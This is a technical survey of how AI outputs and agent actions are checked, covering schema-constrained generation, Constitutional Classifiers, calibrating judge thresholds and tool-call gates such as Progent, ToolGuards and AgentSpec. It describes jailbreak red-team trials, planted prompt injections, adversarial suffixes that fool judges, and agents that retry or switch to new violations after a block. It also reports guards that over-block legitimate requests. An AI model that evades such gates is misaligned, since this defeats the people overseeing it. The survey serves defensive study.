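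OpenAI therefore includes a limit of 0 to 500 on a refund in the mask, while Anthropic rejects a schema that contains such a limit. Anthropic's helper libraries can convert the schema into one the service accepts, but the program must then check the finished reply against the limit.

Providers also limit complexity. Anthropic stops compiling a schema after 180 seconds and allows up to 20 strictly checked tools in a request. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says a first compilation can take about 90 seconds, and allows up to 12 optional fields.

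Rejecting a schema fails closed, as long as the program does not continue without it. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), which presents a dataset for schema-constrained generation, ran GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 2,761 test prompts and counted 245 genuine schema rejections. Size or compilation limits caused 132, and unsupported ways of allowing extra fields caused 89. After a rejection, the test script repeated the request in plain JSON mode. This was sensible in an experiment that needed an answer to every prompt, but in the shop's program the same fallback would fail open, because replies would keep arriving with nothing enforcing the schema.

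A provider can also change which schemas it accepts. In *Structured Output Schema Validation Changed Without Notice* (2026), a developer reported on OpenAI's forum that a schema in daily use for weeks began to fail on the evening of 18 June 2026, with no change on the developer's side. This is one user's account, but a program that depends on such a service needs a plan for when a working schema is suddenly rejected.

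### When the guarantee does not apply

Hoare's {P} C {Q} guarantees Q only if C finishes, and structured outputs have the same condition. A masked reply is always the beginning of a valid one, but the model may never complete it. OpenAI warns that in JSON mode, a model that hasn't been told to write JSON may produce whitespace until it reaches the length limit. The mask allows this because JSON permits whitespace in many places.

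A reply that reaches its length limit may break off in the middle. Both companies mark such replies, and the program has to check for the mark before using the contents. A program that reads values as they arrive, which OpenAI supports, can easily get this wrong. If the model is writing 450 and the text stops after "45", a program that does not wait for the closing bracket will read a plausible but wrong amount.

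Refusals are another exception. When a model declines a request for safety reasons, its reply may not follow the schema. OpenAI puts the refusal message in a separate field. Anthropic reports "refusal" as the stop reason but still returns a success code, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. At launch, OpenAI's guarantee that outputs would match the schema also did not apply when a model made several tool calls at once.

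Anthropic's documentation describes another gap, which nothing in the response flags. If a schema lists permitted values, the reply may contain one of them with different capitalization, such as "Conversation Topic 3" instead of "Conversation topic 3". A schema permitting only "Yes." and "No." would have prevented most of the unexpected answers that STORM's topic check treated as approval, but the program should still ignore capitalization when it compares answers.

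### Whether the mask matches the schema

All of this assumes that the grammar and the schema allow the same replies. Geng and colleagues tested this with 8,950 schemas, most of them from real software, and six constraint engines, including OpenAI's and Google's. They counted how many schemas each engine accepted and for how many of those it produced a valid reply. The table shows the results for function calls and for large GitHub schemas of 100 to 500 fields, as percentages of all schemas in each set.

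| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid reply | Large schemas: accepted | Large schemas: valid reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model only) | 100 | 90 | 100 | 13 |
| Guidance | 98 | 96 | 60 | 41 |
| Llamacpp | 98 | 95 | 61 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 100 | 93 | 69 | 28 |
| Outlines | 99 | 95 | 47 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 89 | 9 | 9 |

Google's Gemini accepted 86% of the function-call schemas and fewer than 1% of the large ones. The companies' engines ran with their own models and the others with a very small one, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The companies' figures date from early 2025. OpenAI rejected most large schemas but produced a valid reply for nearly every one it accepted. The open-source engines accepted far more but failed more often. Some of those failures, especially for Outlines, were timeouts, which don't let invalid replies through.

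Geng and colleagues separated the errors more carefully with the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of examples marked valid or invalid. An engine is under-constrained if it allows an invalid example (a failure of soundness) and over-constrained if it blocks a valid one (a failure of transparency). XGrammar was under-constrained at least once in 38 categories, and Guidance in one. But XGrammar failed to process schemas in only 3 categories, against 25 for Guidance, so XGrammar had avoided these failures partly by enforcing less. A developer who sees only that an engine accepted a schema cannot tell whether it enforces all of it. Running an ordinary validator on the finished reply takes little compute and catches invalid output that an under-constrained engine lets through.

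The effect on speed depends on the engine. When A(s) contains a single token, the engine can write it without running the model. By skipping ahead this way, Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token on the function calls, compared with 15.4 for the model alone. Outlines took about 30, after 3.5 seconds of preparation.

### Form and truth

Suppose a shop owes a customer $45, and its schema limits refunds to between 0 and 500. The model writes 450. The reply is valid JSON, has every required field and respects the limit, but the customer receives ten times the amount owed. OpenAI said when it launched Structured Outputs that a model may still make mistakes inside the values.

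Models often produce valid JSON that contains wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) measured whether models filled fields with the right values from text, images and audio. Nearly all the models could produce valid JSON, but the best value accuracy was 83.0% on text, 67.2% on images and 23.7% on audio.

A schema can even cause a false value. If the amount field requires a number and a customer complains without naming a sum, the model has to make one up. OpenAI warns that a model may invent content when the input has nothing to do with the schema. If the amount field allows null, the model can leave it empty, and the program can then ask the customer for the sum.

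Some errors can be detected from the reply alone. If the model lists three items and a total, a few lines of code can check that the items add up to the total, although JSON Schema can't express this rule. Checking most of the shop's conditions requires data from outside the reply. The program must query its order database to test that the order exists and belongs to this customer, and it needs the price and the earlier refunds to check that r + a ≤ p. Whether $45 is the amount owed depends on the returned goods and the shop's policy, and whether the claim came in time depends on the delivery date.

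With OpenAI, the program could look up the refundable balance first and write it into the schema as the maximum. For an $80 order with $60 already refunded, the maximum would be 20, and the model could not request more. This prevents many requests that the refund function would reject, but the service has to process a new schema for each new limit. The refund function also has to check the balance again when it pays, in case another conversation has refunded the order in the meantime.

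Some properties of a reply can't be checked against a database. A message to the customer can be valid for its text field and still be insulting or dangerous, so a classifier or a person has to judge it.

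## Constitutional Classifiers and the content of a reply

No code can exactly test the rule "this reply gives no help with making chemical weapons", because such help can come in any language or wording, and much of it overlaps with what schools teach. A program that enforces such a rule needs a judge, which is a classifier or language model that scores the text. If the score reaches a threshold, the program blocks the text.

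A judge will miss some violations, which is a failure of soundness, and block some harmless text, which is a failure of transparency. Developers therefore have to measure how often each error happens. Anthropic has published such measurements for Constitutional Classifiers, the judges it built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

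A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to provide what it would normally refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that draw detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a field. They accept that some harmful information will get out, reasoning that building a weapon takes many steps and that a person without training needs reliable help with nearly all of them.

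Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of a 50-step process. A person using an unguarded AI model has a 95% chance of completing each step. With the classifiers, the person gets a full answer 60% of the time and otherwise a vaguer one, which gives a 50% chance of success. The probability per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 8% to about 0.0002%. The calculation assumes that steps are independent and that nobody can recover from a failed one. They acknowledge that real people could ask follow-up questions, so the true reduction is probably much smaller.

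### From written rules to a running score

The "constitution" lists, in ordinary language, the kinds of content that are restricted and permitted. For chemical weapons, it restricts content such as how to purify controlled chemicals, and permits content such as school chemistry and the properties of household products. A model trained to answer everything writes questions in each category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and applying known jailbreak styles. Anthropic adds harmless text from contractors and trains the classifiers on the whole collection. Its staff can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples.

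Including the permitted categories improved detection of violations by over 40%, probably because a classifier that has learned from many harmless chemistry questions can use a stricter threshold without blocking them.

An input classifier checks the prompt before the model replies. An output classifier checks the reply as it streams to the user. The program cannot take back words the user has already read, so the output classifier estimates after every token how likely the finished reply is to be harmful. If q(k) is its estimate after k tokens and θ is the threshold, the program stops the reply at the first k where q(k) > θ.

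At first, training compares every q(k) with the correct label for the whole reply. Over the first three-quarters of training, it gradually replaces q(k) with the highest score so far, because that score determines whether the user sees the rest of the reply.

The output classifier can correctly block a reply but do so only after the user has seen harmful text. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They took each reply that the output classifier had blocked, cut it off at the token where the score crossed the threshold, and had a language model grade the text the user would already have seen. That text was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

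### The automated test and the red-team trial

Anthropic tested two versions of the system, and the best figures for each do not describe a single system. The automated test used classifiers trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical weapons. The test set contained 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from the training examples. Sonnet's own training to refuse stopped 14% of these attempts, and adding the classifiers raised that to more than 95%.

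The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In 5,000 real conversations from Claude.ai, they raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. They blocked chemistry questions more often. Of 1,000 that users had put to a chatbot, they blocked 3.4% that the model would have answered. They also blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, but only 1.5% of those in the easier MMLU. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors.

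For the red-team trial, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an earlier prototype that covered all four types of weapon. The company accepted 405 of 800 applicants, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the prototype to answer ten test questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours attacking it, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

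The participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gave, though nine did so for more than six. When the graders required full detail, no single report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so the trial does not show that a usable system could have done as well.

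The attack in one report at first seemed to succeed on every question because a bug in the surrounding program let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged the reply. A gate can therefore fail even when its classifier is right. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* later reported that participants in a bug bounty on the first-generation system had found one universal jailbreak.

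On a sample of prompts from the trial, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against the model alone, 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. The rate for the model alone is low because participants often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. According to Sharma and colleagues, many of the successful reports relied on weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers. Their long answers scored well but were less useful than an unguarded model's.

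### Base rates and the trade between errors

Even a low rate of false blocks can affect many people, because nearly everyone who uses a model is harmless. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 requests break the rule. A judge that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests will block 95 violations and about 5,000 harmless requests. Fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks break the rule. To raise that share to half, the judge would have to flag fewer than one harmless request in 10,000.

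Because most flags are false alarms, it matters what the program does after a flag. Refusing one reply is mild, since a harmless user can often rephrase the request. Closing the account on the first flag would punish about 53 innocent people for every offender. Sending the flags to human reviewers would give them more than 5,000 cases to read, and so many false alarms might make them careless.

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. Suppose the judge in the example gives each request one of three scores:

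| Score | Share of violations | Share of harmless requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 0.5% | 190 |
| Medium | 4% | 9.5% | 0.42 |
| Low | 1% | 90% | 0.011 |

If the program blocks only requests with high scores, it catches 95 violations and stops 5,000 harmless requests, as described above. If it also blocks requests with medium scores, it catches 99 violations but stops about 100,000 harmless requests. It can catch the last violation only by blocking every request.

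The ratio in the last column divides the probability of a score among violations by its probability among harmless requests. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that if a rule blocks the scores with the highest ratios first, no other rule using the same scores can have fewer false blocks at the same miss rate. To reach a rate between two rows, the program can block a random share of the requests in one of them. For example, blocking all the high scores and a random half of the medium ones misses 3% of violations and blocks 5.25% of harmless requests.

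*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this result to gates for AI agents, alongside a separate theorem about rules that code can test exactly. For a judge with information I, the curve α = roc(β) gives the lowest possible false-block rate α for each miss rate β. Combining judges or wrapping them in further logic cannot beat this curve if they all use I.

A developer can therefore choose a point on the curve or give the judge more information. Better training can bring a poor judge closer to the curve but not past it. Extra information never makes the best possible rule worse, although a particular judge may use it badly.

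The choice of point depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Blocking 95,000 more harmless requests to catch four more violations might be justified if the violations concern weapons capable of mass killing, but it would be absurd for a rule against rude replies.

### The 2026 successor

The first system's output classifier scored the reply without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that scores the reply together with the conversation before it. Testers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often with the new classifier, but it used 50% more compute.

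A classifier that needs little computing time screened all traffic and passed only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one, to reduce the total computation. The first classifier can be quite inaccurate because a false alarm there uses some extra computing time but does not block anyone.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. It reuses activations, the internal numbers that the guarded model has already computed for each token. The probe's score is z = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The paper estimates that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token on an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations per token.

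Training a probe for streamed text raises two problems. A single token with an unusually high score could stop a harmless reply, so the training averages z over 16 tokens. The labels also apply to whole exchanges, and two exchanges may share a harmless beginning before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate over that shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues weight the error at each position in proportion to exp(z̄), where z̄ is the averaged score. This gives very little weight to positions the probe scores as harmless and a lot to confident false alarms.

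When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier share fewer errors than two separate classifiers do.

The table compares the four systems in the paper. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Costs are relative to the last-generation system.

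| System | Cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to believe. The size of the improvement in the refusal rate depends on which system is used for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the previous-generation system had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one.

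The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because testers found so few serious vulnerabilities. If the final system were no better than the last-generation one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 of them on average and, assuming attempts are independent, one or none about 12% of the time. The testers' questions, their rewards and the models being guarded also changed between trials. Still, the newer systems also did better on a stricter measure. Four attacks on the last-generation system got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, compared with one on the exchange classifier and none on the later systems, including in an estimated 1,736 hours of work on the final one.

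Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. A trial that finds no universal jailbreak puts a lower limit on the effort an attacker needs, and only for attackers like those who took part.

The evidence from real use comes from a shadow deployment. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic had the final version score live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. Of every million requests, the probe passed about 55,000 (5.5%) to the classifier, and the system flagged 500 (0.05%), which it would have refused if it had been active. The trial measured the burden on ordinary users well, but it couldn't measure how many violations the system missed, because nobody knew which requests were violations.

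### Setting a threshold from examples

A developer who wants to limit misses needs examples of violations. Ray uses conformal calibration, a method that works for any judge and any pattern of scores. Let n be the number of known violations, δ the highest acceptable chance that at least one violation gets through in a run of the agent, and H the number of actions in that run. The developer calculates

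k = (n + 1) × δ / H, rounded down,

and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score among the known violations. With 99 examples, a single action and a 5% limit, k is 5. Four of the known violations score below the threshold, and on average the gate will miss no more than 5% of new ones. This guarantee requires future violations to resemble the examples, as though someone had drawn both from one well-shuffled pile.

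Whenever examples are scarce or the limit is strict, k is zero and the program has to block everything. Keeping k above zero with a 5% limit takes at least 19 example violations for a single action and 399 for a run of 20 actions. Calibrating on whole runs removes the division by H, but the developer then needs complete runs that resemble future ones.

Ray tested 23 judges, including small open models, commercial models and dedicated safety classifiers, on 97 harmless user tasks and 35 attacker goals. These came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while attackers plant instructions in its data. The probability that a judge scored a random attacker goal above a random harmless task ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, where guessing would give 0.5. Larger models were not reliably better. No judge was detectably better than Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model that scored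 0.813, but the test was too small to show that any were equal to it.

The method used half of the 35 violations to set the threshold and the other half to test it. With 18 examples and a 5% limit, k = 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to zero, so all 23 judges had to block everything. At a 10% limit, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless tasks. At a 20% limit, it missed 13.8% of violations, but the uncertainty range reached 26.4%, so it was not confirmed to have met the limit.

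These results are somewhat unfair to the judges, because each saw only a line of instructions without the conversation or the tool call. An attacker's goal, such as sending a payment, can look harmless when nothing shows who asked for it. The results still show that a team with a few dozen known violations cannot expect a tight guarantee without unacceptable drawbacks.

A judge's accuracy on one kind of violation may not carry over to another, either. Ray also tested Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to detect harmful content. It caught 85% of violations in a small set of tool calls but only 54% of the AgentDojo goals, with a false-block rate of about 10% in both tests.

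### Attackers and blocked agents

The rate of false blocks depends on ordinary users, whose questions next month will be much like this month's. Attackers change their prompts when one fails, so the rate of misses can shift as they adapt. For the tests in the 2026 paper, Anthropic set its classifiers' thresholds to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. This is a reasonable way to limit false blocks, but it is little help in predicting how many attacks will succeed.

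Calibrating on violations does not solve the problem if the people who produced them were not trying to fool the judge. Ray considers an attacker who can change the text the judge reads, within some limit, while the action itself stays the same. If this raises the miss rate by at most η per action, the upper limit on the chance of an unsafe run rises from δ to δ + Hη, where H is the number of actions in the run. For a run of 20 actions with δ = 5%, an attacker who can raise the miss rate by up to 2 percentage points per action raises the limit to 45%.

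The developer can compensate by calibrating to δ/H − η instead of δ/H. In this example δ/H is 0.25%, so this works only if η is below 0.25 percentage points. In an experiment with 11 judges, a fixed 16-token addition raised the miss rate of eight by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B went from missing 23% of violations to missing 80%. The other three judges showed no clear change. Ray used a single threshold, so the effect may differ at others. The experiment also gives only a minimum for what an attacker could achieve. Establishing a reliable maximum for the effect of such rewordings remains an open problem.

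For an agent, the gate also changes what happens next. A blocked agent may give up, find a legitimate way to do the task or try another violation. Ray proves that a developer cannot tell which from records of the agent running without a gate. Two agents can behave identically until they are blocked, after which one finishes safely and the other attempts a new violation. Their ungated records and the judge's scores are the same, but the second agent needs a gate that keeps working after the first block. The developer has to run the agent with the gate in place to find out how it responds.

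Ray did this on 949 AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions, using a small open model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, as the agent. One gate used the same version as its judge, the other used a 3-billion-parameter version, and each had its own threshold.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
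| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The smaller judge's gate stopped most attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The harm is clearest in the 560 tasks set in an office workspace, where the gate blocked 85% of calls and reduced completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%, even though no attack succeeded there without a gate. The reduction from 45 attacks to 30 with the larger judge was not statistically significant.

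In a paired rerun of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge's gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking redirected the agent. Some may have been chance, since results also varied between runs without a gate, with 45 successful attacks on these tasks in the first run and 38 in the second. But the larger judge's figures suggest that testing a gate only on recorded calls could make it look considerably more useful than it is.

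### Google's judge for tool calls

Google now offers businesses a judge of this kind. Its semantic governance policies, a preview feature of the Gemini platform, use a language model to check each tool call an agent proposes. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call*, the judge checks whether the call follows the company's plain-language rules and whether it matches what the user requested. The second check is on by default. If a call fails either check, the system blocks it and replaces the agent's whole response with a denial message. The system also logs the judge's verdict and reasons.

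Google's example is a finance team's agent that can search and read files, send email and delete drafts. Under company policy, quarterly results may go only to example.com addresses until they are officially announced. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. In another case, a document contains a hidden instruction to delete a folder of drafts, and the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

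The check for the user's intent is promising because it gives the judge information that the test of 23 judges left out. Ray measured the value of such information with 123 pairs of identical tool calls, where the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from a tool's output. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call a higher risk score in 116 pairs, but one with 3 billion gave both calls the same score in 108. Whether a judge uses the conversation therefore depends heavily on the model. The intent check also doesn't protect against a user who asks for something harmful, so the company's written rules have to cover that case.

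Help Net Security quotes Deepti Sehrawat, an engineer at Google, warning that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. This is a particular problem with agents, which can try again after a refusal. If a judge catches a certain violation 95% of the time and each verdict is independent, an agent that tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one violation through. The program could reduce this risk by counting refusals and escalating to a person after the second or third.

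Before a company turns enforcement on, Sehrawat recommends a dry run, in which the judge records its verdicts without blocking anything. A dry run is a good way to find false blocks, but it has the same limits as Anthropic's shadow deployment. If one call in 10,000 breaks a rule, a trial of 10,000 calls will contain about one violation, too few to estimate a miss rate. The agent also never receives a refusal, so the company doesn't learn what the agent does after being refused.

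The judge bases its decision on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the company's rules. Sehrawat therefore advises companies to include in the agent's instructions any fact that a rule depends on, such as the date of the earnings announcement. If the company postpones the announcement and nobody updates the date, the judge may allow an email that it should block.

Sehrawat also notes that the system does not evaluate streamed responses. This is a gap in complete mediation. A developer who turns on streaming to make an agent feel faster could accidentally remove the check, unless the program blocks tool calls that arrive in a stream. Anthropic's classifiers score text while it streams because users read it immediately. But a tool call has no effect until the program runs it, so the program can stream text to the user and still hold the call until the judge has evaluated all of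 it.

Google presents the policies as an addition to a company's other controls. In its example, a judge is needed to decide whether an email contains unreleased results, but ordinary code can check whether every recipient has an address at example.com. A few lines of code could hold every email to an outside address for human approval until the announcement. If the judge then missed the results in an email to an investor, the email would still be held, though the finance team would also have to approve some harmless messages.

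## Rule checks on an airline agent's tool calls

Whether a customer may cancel a flight usually depends on dates, ticket types and insurance records. Ordinary code can check these exactly, so a gate for such rules mostly doesn't need a judge. But airlines write their policies for human staff, so someone has to translate them into code. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM Research system that uses language models to do this before the agent goes live. The resulting code, called ToolGuards, runs before each tool call.

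The researchers tested it on the airline part of the τ-bench benchmark, in which a simulated customer talks to an agent that can look up and change bookings. The agent has 14 tools, six of which change data.

### From policy document to guard code

The benchmark's policy lets a customer cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, a customer with an economy or basic economy ticket needs travel insurance to cancel. The agent must get the customer's explicit confirmation before it cancels anything.

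A language model reads the document and lists the rules that apply to each tool, with the passages that support them. All the conditions above apply to cancel_reservation. The model then splits the rules into their smallest parts, merges duplicates and sets aside any rule that a program could not check with the information available at the time of the call. For each remaining rule, it writes examples of requests that comply and requests that don't. An employee can correct the list on a screen that shows which passages no rule covers.

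In the next stage, a model turns the examples into tests and writes a guard function for each tool. Software checks the code for errors, runs the tests and reports any failures to the model, which tries again until every test passes or it runs out of attempts.

For an economy ticket, the cancellation guard should allow the call only if

Y and (t ≤ 24 or K or I),

where Y means that the customer has confirmed, t is the number of hours since booking, K means that the airline cancelled the flight, and I means that the customer has insurance whose conditions are met.

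Suppose a customer booked an uninsured economy ticket 30 hours ago and has changed their plans. The model requests cancel_reservation with the booking number. The guard looks up the booking through a read-only tool and finds that t is 30 and K and I are false. It blocks the call and tells the model which rule it would break, so the model can explain this to the customer. The same call would pass at 20 hours with a confirmation. Because t comes from the database, the customer cannot change the result by claiming they booked this morning.

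Confirmation is harder to test, because the guard has to find it in the conversation. A search for the word "yes" would accept "Yes, if I get all my money back", even though that reply is conditional. An airline could avoid the problem by showing the customer a button and recording the click, so that code could look up Y as it does other facts.

### What the guards achieved

Zwerdling and colleagues ran the 22 tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, ten times each. An attempt succeeded if the database ended in the correct state. The agent succeeded in 45.0% of attempts with the policy only in the prompt, and in 68.5% with automatically generated guards. The number of tasks it completed correctly all ten times was 5 without the guards and 11 with them.

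The researchers also tried repeating the policy to the model before each action and asking it to reconsider. This produced 786 warnings, compared with 217 from the guards, but raised the number of tasks completed all ten times to only 6. The model could ignore these warnings, while a guard's refusal stopped the call.

At a success rate of 68.5%, the agent failed in 31.5% of attempts, but some of those failures may have come from misunderstanding the customer or giving up rather than from violations that the guards let through. The τ-bench paper attributes only a quarter of failures across the whole benchmark to agents misunderstanding the rules. The test left out the 28 tasks in which the customer's request is allowed, so it measured the benefit of the guards but not how often they obstruct legitimate requests.

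Guards of this kind also cannot catch omissions. If a customer is entitled to cancel and the agent refuses, the agent breaks the policy without calling any tool, so no guard runs.

### Errors in translation

The guard code always gives the same answer for the same data, but the translation that produced it can be wrong. GPT-4o, the best model overall at listing rules, found 77% of the relevant passages. If it misses a passage and no reviewer notices, the program has no guard for that rule and gives no sign that one is missing. When the researchers added irrelevant policies to the document, as a real company's handbook might contain, GPT-4o's combined score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly included passages, fell from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.73.

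Writing the guards' code introduced further errors. One researcher wrote 61 tests by hand, and another reviewed them. Working from a list of rules prepared by people, GPT-4.1 wrote guards that passed 82% of these tests on average, while GPT-4o's passed 31%. GPT-4.1's average fell to 75% when it used the automatically generated list. More of the failures came from tests where the guard should have allowed the call than from tests where it should have blocked it, often because the code contained invented elements and could not finish running. A guard that fails this way blocks the call, which protects the airline but would prevent some customers from cancelling tickets they have a right to cancel.

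The automatic tests do not catch every mistake because they come from the same reading of the policy as the code. If the model overlooks the word "otherwise", it may conclude that economy passengers always need insurance. It will then write a test that expects the guard to refuse when an uninsured customer tries to cancel after two hours, and the faulty guard will pass. An employee who knows the policy would probably spot the error more easily in that test than in the code, so the tests are worth reviewing.

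### Progent and AgentSpec

IBM's guards apply one company's policy to every conversation. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead generates rules for each task, so that an agent asked to summarise emails cannot send any. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool when the arguments meet conditions such as a maximum value, membership of a list or a text pattern. Forbidding rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

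In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. A language model writes a rule that allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs more tools, so the model proposes adding them to the rule. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, so the model might propose adding the email tool too.

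Progent handles this risk by comparing the old and new policies. If the old policy already allows every call that the new one allows, Progent adopts the new policy automatically. Otherwise it asks for approval, which comes from a person or a preset rule. Progent makes the comparison with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. The attacker may fool the model that writes the policies, but cannot add permissions without approval.

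On AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks with planted instructions, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before on both. Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every expansion in these tests to simulate a careless user, so the guarantee against new permissions was not in force, and the improvement came from the quality of the rules the model wrote. Even the rules the model wrote from the user's request alone, before the agent had read any untrusted text, reduced the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. With approval turned on, 6% of rule updates on AgentDojo would have needed it.

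Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. If a user asks the agent to book a hotel and a planted review persuades it to choose the attacker's hotel, the rules still permit the booking.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which developers write their own rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and what to do if they are all true. For example, a rule can run before any money transfer, check whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, ask the user to approve the transfer. A rule can also stop the agent, run a chosen action or ask the model to reconsider. The conditions are functions in ordinary code that can read everything the agent has done so far, so they can express more than Progent's conditions, which refer only to the current call.

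| System | What a rule can examine | If no rule applies | Source of the rules in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolGuards | Arguments, conversation, database | Allow | Models, from a policy document |
| Progent | Arguments of the current call | Block | Mostly a model, from the user's task |
| AgentSpec | The request and the run so far | Allow | Researchers, by hand |

Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe program executions by a coding agent. The rules flagged 333 (79%) of the 422 programs that the agent tried to run in response to risky instructions. In two categories, the agent's 58 programs did not contain the fault that the instructions asked for. Excluding those programs, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and allowed a different 58 of them as harmless.

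These results depend on rules written for the hazards in the test. With such rules, a simulated household robot completed no dangerous tasks in any of the ten categories, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robot's rules from a few examples, they caught only 71% of dangerous cases, although 96% of what they flagged was dangerous. If a system allows any action that no rule mentions, its developers must anticipate each hazard, which is harder in a real home than in a benchmark with ten known categories.

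### Amazon's gateway

Amazon sells a tool-call gate as part of its Bedrock AgentCore service. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the gate runs outside the agent's code, so a security team can change the rules without changing that code. Companies can write rules in plain language, which the service converts into Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules.

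Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example of a Cedar rule that lets users with the role "refund-agent" make refunds below 200. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids something overrides one that permits it. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and evaluation is quick because the language has no loops. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* points out that these properties make it easier to predict what a set of rules will do.

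The example rule limits each refund but not their total, the same flaw as in the shop's test a ≤ p. Plain language can also be mistranslated when it is converted into Cedar, as in IBM's test, so a company should read the resulting rules before using them.

Like the delay in Railway's dashboard, the gate has no effect on requests that reach a tool by another route.

### The cost of checking every call

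In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) measured how much a gate slows an agent down. Aegis intercepts tool calls, collects all the text in their arguments and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as commands that delete a database table. It then applies the company's own rules and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. If the arguments contain too much nested text to examine fully, Aegis treats the call as suspicious.

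Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. The gate ran on the same local system as the agent. Delays would be longer if the gate were in another data centre or its rules required several database queries, though probably still short compared with the model's response time. When a call needs human approval, the agent stops completely for up to five minutes while it waits.

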